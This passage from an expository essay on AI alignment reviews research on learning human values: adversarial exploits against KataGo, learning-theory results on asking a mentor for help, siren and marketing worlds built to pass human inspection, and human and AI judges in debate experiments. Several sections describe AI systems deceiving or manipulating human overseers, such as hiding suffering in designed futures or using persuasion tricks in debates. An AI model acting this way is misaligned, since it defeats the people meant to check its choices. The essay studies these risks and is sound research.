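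Later work has used parts of this design. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) compares its method with a modified ReQueST that starts from an expert demonstration and uses an exact physics simulator. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) names ReQueST as the closest earlier method. Both methods learn a reward model from human feedback on simulated behaviour, but the paper lists ReQueST's continual cycle of queries and retraining as a difference. Both papers address much smaller problems than choosing a future.

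### Repairing exploits in Go

Adaptive querying needs few questions only if fixing some exploits also fixes others. The game of Go provides a test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing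 power used to train KataGo. Human experts can also learn to win this way.

Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions that contained the ring pattern, trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, and built a defender with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the attacks already known, but new attackers beat the three defended programs in 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

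These results count against the hope that a capable system will generalise from a few corrections as a person would. Someone who understood why the ring was in danger would presumably recognise the variations. The defenders also had advantages that a value model for futures would lack. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can lose any number of games while it learns.

The analogy is limited because the attackers trained by playing against the defender over and over, while a system that chooses among futures need not contain anything that searches so hard for weaknesses. The defenders also had to play every move without help, whereas adaptive querying lets people reject the highest-rated option when the value model is wrong about it. The Go experiments therefore suggest that people may have to keep rejecting exploits for a long time, but they don't suggest that a bad option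 will get past them.

### When correcting mistakes afterwards is enough

If people can't check every decision in advance, they could check some of them afterwards and retrain the system. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that this is enough when a situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

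If the system meets a new kind of case and handles it badly, people label some examples and retrain the system, and the damage in the meantime is small. Neither the training data nor the value model has to cover the new case in advance. The majority-vote learner described earlier makes only one mistake when a single future is bad, so it would do very well here.

But that mistake is accepting the bad future. If that future is a catastrophe, nobody will be there to retrain the system, however low its average error. Christiano's condition also requires that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training faster than people can respond. He used the condition to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making sure that a system never fails badly, and didn't claim that the world meets it.

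Much of what a chatbot does is low-stakes in this sense, but a choice between futures for humanity is not. A system that makes both kinds of decision would have to know which ones to ask people about before acting.

### A mentor who can be asked for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. An agent acts for T steps. At each step it observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor what to do. The mentor follows a fixed policy m, so when asked, it shows the agent the action m(x).

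The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

When mistakes are irreversible, small risks add up. If every step has a 99.9 per cent chance of going well, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's. If the mentor is almost always safe, low regret means the agent is too.

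Plaut and colleagues want the agent's total regret to approach zero, and they also want it to ask for help at a smaller and smaller share of steps. This is much more demanding than the usual goal in learning theory, which is to bring the average regret per step towards zero. An agent that made 100 fatal errors in a million steps could still meet the usual goal.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It has to infer from the mentor's past actions what is safe now. The assumption that allows this is *local generalisation*:

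| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations and L is a fixed number. Both payoffs are for the same situation x. The first is for the mentor's action in x, and the second is for the action that the mentor took in a different situation, x′. If a driving instructor brakes when a pedestrian is 20 metres away, braking at 21 metres should be almost as safe as whatever the instructor would do there.

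This requires only that the mentor's advice carry over from one situation to the next, not that value vary smoothly. A mentor who always takes the same action meets this requirement even if payoffs jump between situations. The requirement fails when the right action changes abruptly and the old one becomes very dangerous.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss such a case in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Suppose the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 millimetres. If distance were the difference in size, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would look almost identical, but a better description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, but it needs to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. The measurement has to reflect every difference that matters to safety, much as the list of 300 features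 had to include everything of value.

### Why local generalisation is not enough

Local generalisation alone does not let an agent avoid catastrophe with few questions. An agent's number of queries is *sublinear* if the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero as T grows. According to the first theorem of Plaut and colleagues, such an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the mentor would be certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent was almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

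In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Since both actions are safe where two sections meet, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The mentor's action in one section therefore doesn't show which action is safe in any other.

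Suppose there are a million sections, L is 1, and the agent acts for 100 million steps but asks only 10,000 questions. Its questions can cover at most 1 per cent of the sections. In the others it guesses, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in two million, and one in four million on average. The agent makes about 50 million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

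A million questions, one per section, would make this agent perfectly safe however long it ran. But in the theorem, the number of sections grows with T, so the mentor's policy always has more detail than the questions can reveal. If the policy's level of detail is fixed, a finite number of questions can be enough.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The class can have a finite VC dimension if situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The coverage coefficient K from the last section is then at most 1/σ. Alternatively, the class can have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the situations could force on the best possible learner.

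In either case, total regret and the share of steps with queries both approach zero as T grows. If d is the relevant dimension, total regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T.

In the Littlestone case, σ drops out of the formula.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and reduces the weights of policies that would have acted differently. At other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor took that policy's action in a similar enough earlier situation, the algorithm takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help.

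The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the risk from each one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with one-dimensional situations and a million steps, the method allows about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1 per cent. With a billion steps it allows ten times as many mistakes, but each carries a hundredth of the risk, so the total falls to about 0.1 per cent.

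Risk only accumulates during any one run. Total risk is still lower for longer runs because designers choose stricter settings for them, including a narrower definition of a familiar situation, and the agent asks more questions in total.

The guarantee still depends on local generalisation. Without it, a single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would need to make none. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding every mistake can be impossible, even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are well spread.

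### Why the questions never stop

A sublinear number of queries can still exceed any finite limit as the search continues. In a million one-dimensional steps, the algorithm just described asks about 100,000 random questions, or one every ten steps. In a trillion steps, it asks about 10 billion. The share of steps with a random question falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the total grows 100,000-fold. In general, the expected number of random questions over T steps in n dimensions is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which has no upper limit.

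The 2025 paper has an algorithm that asks somewhat less often. Its random questions alone number T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) on average:

| Numbers describing each situation (n) | Share of steps with a query, in a million steps | Share of steps with a query, in a trillion steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10²² |
| 300 | 98% | 96% | 10⁶⁰² |

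Requests for help in unfamiliar situations add to these. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent's questions must cover an n-dimensional space. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to reduce the number of questions considerably. With 300 numbers per situation, the agent would practically never become independent.

A simpler class can need far fewer questions. Suppose a car's sensor gives random readings between 0 and 1, and the car should brake whenever a reading exceeds 0.5, a cut-off the agent doesn't know. The agent asks the mentor only when a reading falls between the highest one at which the mentor drove on and the lowest one at which the mentor braked. It never makes a mistake, and on average it asks about 27 questions in a million steps and 55 in a trillion.

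Even here the total number of questions keeps growing, because the gap between those two readings never closes completely. If the agent ever stopped asking, it would eventually meet a reading in the gap and might get it wrong. A finite number of questions can therefore keep the risk low for a fixed number of decisions, but not for an unlimited number, unless the class is so simple that finitely many answers determine the right action everywhere.

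### Environments with no way back

The 2024 model only requires the agent to avoid catastrophe, while the 2025 extension also requires it to achieve something. The agent's actions now affect which situations come next, some changes are permanent, and nothing resets the agent to its starting point.

Trial and error doesn't work when some mistakes are irreversible. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell them apart without trying one, unless it can ask a mentor, in which case a single question is enough.

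Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The average shortfall per step therefore approaches zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but makes their own choices, so an agent that enters Hell on the first step still falls short, even if it then does as well as possible there.

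The proof splits the shortfall into the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations and the part that comes from ending up in worse situations. Local generalisation now applies to what happens next, so following advice from a similar situation gives nearly the same probabilities for the next one. An agent that rarely departs from the mentor's actions in ways that matter will therefore probably stay on a path much like the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues show that the total shortfall is at most T + 1 times the regret bound for the version that only avoids catastrophe.

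The result guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, who doesn't have to be optimal. That is valuable if the mentor is a skilled surgeon whose time is scarce. There would be much less reason to build a superintelligence that did no better than its human mentors, although it could still be faster and cheaper. If it considered plans that no mentor had tried, nearly every situation would be unfamiliar, so it would have to ask nearly every time, and people might not know the answers.

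The theorem also requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and to measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the second requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### Knowing where the answers are unreliable

In these theorems, the mentor's answers always accurately reflect the mentor's policy. If people's answers are unreliable in certain cases, knowing which cases might help, and *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to calculate how much. It is a working paper, open to revision, and it sets out experiments without reporting results.

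It considers two possible worlds, which differ only in a set of hard cases that make up a share α of all cases. In the hard cases, an answer favours the truly better action with a probability of 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. In all other cases the answers are coin flips. Let γ be the average loss from following the policy that is best in the wrong world. Gaikwad's lower bound says that after n queries, the worst-case expected loss is at least

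(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

If a *calibration oracle* flags the hard cases, the paper claims that the loss can be brought down to η with about

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, reducing the loss to 1 per cent of γ would take at least about 4,000 queries by the first formula, and about 23,000 would be enough by the second.

The second claim fails for the model as the paper defines it. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and that in hard cases A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. In the first world, answers favour A with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second, they favour B with probability 1/2 − ε, so they also favour A with probability 1/2 + ε. Because the answers have the same probabilities in both worlds, no number of them can show which world is real, with or without an oracle. The lower bound is still true but far too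 weak, since the loss in the worse world can never fall below γ/2.

Both formulas make sense if answers in hard cases are noisy but honest, favouring the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds. But then the lower bound applies equally to a learner with an oracle, because n counts every case that comes up, and flagging hard cases doesn't make them come up more often. The proof therefore doesn't show that an oracle helps by the paper's own measure.

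A flag could still save human effort, because people would have to answer questions about only the hard cases, which are about 230 of the 23,000 in the example. The paper's lower bound shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so it gives no reason to think that some loss must always remain, despite the subtitle *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

Gaikwad suggests building a flag by training two preference models on separate data and looking for cases where their predictions differ. This could find cases where people's answers are inconsistent. But if people all make the same mistake, both models will learn it and make the same prediction, so the flag will mark those cases as reliable.

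## Whether people can judge the futures they are shown

The replies so far have mostly assumed that people answer correctly when they judge a future. Adaptive querying depends most on this assumption, because human approval is the last check before the system acts. In the earlier example, people rejected about ten exploits before the search reached an ordinary option. If they had a one in ten chance of approving each exploit, they would have a 65 per cent chance of approving at least one.

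Extra judgements solve this problem if people's mistakes are independent. If five people see every proposal and all of them have to approve it, a given exploit gets through only one time in 100,000. But an exploit that works on a weakness they share could fool all five.

Shared mistakes can come from *deception*, where people believe something false about a future or don't know something important about it. Learning one more fact would change their answer. Shared mistakes can also come from *framing*, where people know the relevant facts but their answer depends on how the facts are presented. A deeper problem is *missing concepts*. People may be unable to understand part of what is at stake, and they may have no settled answer to give.

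Collecting more judgements doesn't by itself fix any of these problems. People who see the same misleading description will keep making the same mistakes. Asking a question in several wordings may show that the answer depends on the wording, but not which wording gets the right answer. If people have no settled view, averaging a million of their answers gives a very precise number that doesn't measure anything.

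### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong introduced siren worlds in 2014 with a thought experiment about deception. In it, an evil superintelligence can only design futures and show them to people, along with a plan for bringing each one about. If people approve of a future, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. So the system designs a future that people find irresistible but that contains terrible hidden suffering.

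People judge a future using what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the places they look, the questions they ask next, the summary statistics they use, and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. However clever these criteria are, they are far simpler than a universe. In the running example, if people always examine the same 50 of the 300 features, about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ different lists will look identical to them.

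Unpredictable checks would help somewhat. If people examined 50 features at random, they would have only about a 2 per cent chance of missing every bad feature in a future that had 20 of them. But they would miss a single bad feature 83 per cent of the time, and one can be enough to make a future worthless, as the example of consciousness showed.

Even without an evil designer, an unlimited search for the future that does best under inspection can find a siren world by accident, if any exist among the possible futures.

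Armstrong then questions his own argument, because it may be easier to be happy than to be miserable and pretend to be happy. A siren world has to contain both the suffering and everything needed to conceal it, so genuinely good worlds may be much more common. In that case, someone who chose at random among the top contenders would probably get a good one.

He answers with *marketing worlds*, which are built entirely to pass inspection but don't conceal any particular evil. In his example, one superintelligence has a population of happy, independent people and doesn't compel them to do anything. Another has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. If an outsider ranks the two worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know, the one with the puppets has a clear advantage. Adding checks doesn't remove this advantage, because a search will then favour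 worlds that pass those checks too.

This answer is convincing only if making a world look good takes fewer resources than making it good. Suppose a world has 100 units of resources, and each unit used to make lives better adds one point to its inspection score. If each unit used on appearances adds 1.2 points, the top-scoring world uses all its resources on appearances. If each adds only 0.9, the top-scoring world uses them all to make lives better. A search that returns only the top-scoring world gives the same result however common good worlds are.

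Inspectors therefore need tests that a future is unlikely to pass unless it is good. Arithmetic has tests like this. A student who gets a thousand long multiplications right without a calculator has almost certainly done the multiplications. It is harder to think of such a test for happiness, which people normally judge from what others say and do. Armstrong's remedy was to search less, as in his 25 decisions and his limits on the number of worlds.

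### Humans who serve ants

Armstrong's inspectors would reject a siren world if they could see all of it. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, is concerned with options that people's concepts don't fit. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could never have thought of, so he imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. These humans are supposed to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and he assumes that whatever method the ants used has worked.

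In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside a colony and then kill it with spears. Sometimes it eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but the arrangement maximises their satisfaction on average. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have predicted this, and the humans cannot explain it to them afterwards.

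According to Conitzer, if the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. He contrasts the farms with the familiar story of an AI system that turns everything into paperclips, an outcome people can easily imagine and try to prevent.

Still, people might be able to judge a plan's results in familiar terms even if its methods were beyond them. An ant wouldn't need to understand farming to object to being eaten, and if ants could keep track of how many of them anteaters were eating, a rise in that number would be a warning. Judging results this way could be enough for the safety version of coverage, provided everything that could go badly wrong would show up in familiar terms.

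Another memoir describes a stricter rule, under which the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus appears, the humans steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand that. Many colonies collapse. People would face a similar loss if they let a system choose only among futures they had already judged.

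The last memoir is by an ant spaceship engineer. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at an accelerated rate. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour, though its members disagree about how to do so.

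The ants would have a clear view about the farms if they understood them. It is much less clear that they would have any view about relativistic travel, because an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature. Conitzer doubts that the question is even meaningful. The Council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own theory of what is good for ants. If some of a superintelligence's options are to people as relativistic travel is to ants, no number of queries will reveal what people want about them.

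### Ways out of the ant problem

Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions with enough effort and assistance.

Because humans appeared so recently, he doubts one reason for believing this, that human intelligence is already close to a peak. He finds it more plausible that language and culture can keep extending what people understand. But that would be enough only if nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions, as possible evidence against it, that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development.

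Language makes the comparison with ants look too pessimistic, because people, unlike ants, regularly learn concepts that nobody had a few centuries ago. There may still be a limit to what people can understand.

Another possible solution is *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If this view is correct, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover these facts, and it might then act on them, either on its own or with encouragement from its designers. But Conitzer cautions that people might not want the right thing to happen if it turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

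Moral realism would do little to defend value learning in any case. If it is true, the future might go well because the system had worked out for itself what was good. People's answers might help the system get started, but they would no longer settle the value of unfamiliar futures.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term is modelled on "NP-complete" in computer science. Researchers who find that a problem is NP-complete usually stop looking for a fast method that always works, but they still find methods that work reasonably well in practice. Conitzer hopes for something similar for alignment, perhaps with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection.

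### Human values under distribution shift

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, thinks people could lack settled answers well before they face anything like the gap between ants and humans. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspects that people's values produce more or less random answers outside a small and poorly understood range of situations.

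In one of his examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, even with no plan to resume it, whether the same creatures could be recreated from a random seed, or whether identical copies are running elsewhere. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because if switching it off would be fine, leaving it on might waste resources that could do a lot of good elsewhere.

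One reader answered these questions with a principle against irreversibly destroying anything unique. Dai objected that this leaves out whether the creatures are suffering. The principle is another standard that works well only in familiar cases, where a person's death is also the loss of someone irreplaceable.

A system that sincerely tries to help can make this worse. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or offer them something like social media but much more addictive. By looking for what people like most, it might in effect be searching for the weak points in their values. A value model that predicted people's answers perfectly would have the same weak points, so over-optimisation could happen even without prediction errors.

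Some readers thought Dai was too pessimistic, because people have used explicit reasoning to cope with a world very unlike the one they evolved in, and it may help them notice when a question is beyond their ability to judge. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But the two sometimes make the same mistake, and he doubted that the check would still work under much stronger optimisation than people normally face.

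Another reader asked how someone's values could be wrong about what that person values. Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random reactions as someone's real values and then maximise them. This is reasonable, but it means people's answers count only within some range, and we can't tell from the answers alone where that range ends.

### Debate

AI systems could strengthen the replies to the argument by helping people to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has won. Training rewards each system for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's false claims.

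Debate lets a person judge a very large argument by checking a small part of it. Suppose a system argues that its plan will lead to a good future, and the argument has a million steps that each take a minute to check. Checking them all would take one person about eight years of 40-hour weeks. In a simple debate, an opponent names one step that it claims is wrong, and the person checks only that step. An honest opponent can win by pointing to a mistake if the argument contains one. If it doesn't, any step the opponent names will turn out to be fine.

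In the original analysis of debate, an honest debater might have needed an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It also proves that a fixed number of human judgements is enough, however long the computation is. A misplaced comma in a legal contract can cost millions, but a person judging a debate about the contract would have to look at only a few sentences, whatever its length.

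*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. If the correct answer depends on all n bits of a problem, the judge must read at least on the order of log n bits. For a one-petabyte description of a future, log₂ n is only about 53. If results like these applied to futures, the query budget would hardly be an obstacle to checking a proposed plan.

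The results on debate apply only if a person could in principle have checked the whole argument, which Brown-Cohen et al. call a key limitation. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) objects that this condition excludes cases where a system can find a good answer efficiently but can't produce an argument of manageable length that people can follow. He adds that debate requires the human judge to be correct and unbiased.

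That last requirement is strict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random variation in people's answers, which repeating the debate can average out. But if people consistently misjudge one kind of step, and one step in 1,000 is of that kind, a million-step argument contains about 1,000 steps they will misjudge. A dishonest opponent needs to find only one of them, just as one overrated option is enough to mislead a strong search.

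The debaters also have to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters know this from earlier training or learn it while debating. The debaters must therefore still generalise from what people have said before, even though each debate uses only a small number of human judgements. After training, the system runs debates without any human judge and accepts an answer unless the opponent finds a flaw.

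Debate is most promising against deception. If a siren world hides its suffering in one region, an opponent can tell people where to look, and a limited inspection may then be enough. Debate would not help if people failed to recognise the suffering even when they saw it.

Other forms of assisted judgement have similar strengths and limits. In iterated amplification, for example, AI systems help a person answer a hard question by answering smaller questions it depends on. This method also relies on people judging the smaller questions correctly and on those answers being enough to answer the hard one.

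### How well people judge debates

Experiments suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks facts. In some, the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes smaller gains over a single adviser in later experiments on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic.

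Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without hiding any text from them. The questions were about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a false one. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

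Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a short debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Judges who instead questioned a single adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. These results are good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges who read a debate finished only 7.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two groups also finished only about nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of about 100 people.

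Combining judges' answers improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made no measurable difference. Confidence was also informative. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judges were that confident.

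These figures come from lay people who read a few hundred words. Experts with more time might do much better, but choosing a future would require far greater accuracy. If people approved a quarter of bad proposals, they would have a 94 per cent chance of approving at least one of the ten exploits in the earlier example.

Carro and colleagues found that using weaker AI models as judges was an unreliable way to stretch a limited supply of human judgements. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges did no better. In panels of copies of one model, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it.

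Debate can also introduce framing problems. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway readers by padding its argument, using professional-sounding jargon, reasoning fallaciously or exploiting people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. The evidence available to both sides stayed the same.

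The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick influenced at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have less effect. But a debater trained against human judges would also keep whatever tricks worked.

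Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the study used only four mystery stories and the real culprit's accuser spoke first in the same two every time. Those two may have been easier to solve.

Only 30 per cent of the judges could say which side had used a trick. These judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Recognising a trick may therefore protect people from it. But the judges answered the question about tricks after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

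Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, which have made decisions more consistent in other settings. In their study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, while those who gave only other reasons were right 46 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that a checklist would have helped the second group, but that would be easy to test.

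Wei Dai points out that it is easier to train a system to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. Changes in people's minds are easy to measure, but training a system to protect people requires someone to first distinguish manipulation from useful information. Debate gives both sides the same easily measured goal of persuading the judge, so it works against manipulation only to the extent that exposing a trick wins more debates than using one.

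### Questions without settled answers

Debate helps least with missing concepts. Like earlier theory, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as a function that answers yes or no to every question. The aim is to use as few of these answers as possible. If people have no settled view about whether to switch off the game with the conscious-seeming creatures, though, such a function can represent what they would say at a particular moment but not what they value.

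Debaters could still teach people new concepts and show them considerations they had missed. This might give a settled answer to a question that lacked one. It would work for the ants' farms if somebody could teach an ant what a farm is, but it is less clear that it would work for relativistic travel. The teaching could also influence which answer people reach.

Dai suggests basing a system's goals on what idealised people would conclude. These might be detailed simulations of human brains, living together in a safe and familiar environment where nobody could manipulate them. Running them might take too much computing power, so the system would use what it learns from actual people as evidence of what the idealised ones would think. It could later stop relying on actual people if something had corrupted their values.

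This would protect the judges from manipulation and give them more time. It would produce a settled answer only if careful reflection led people to much the same conclusion whichever arguments they considered first. If two equally careful groups reached opposite conclusions about the game, the system would need another reason to follow one of them.
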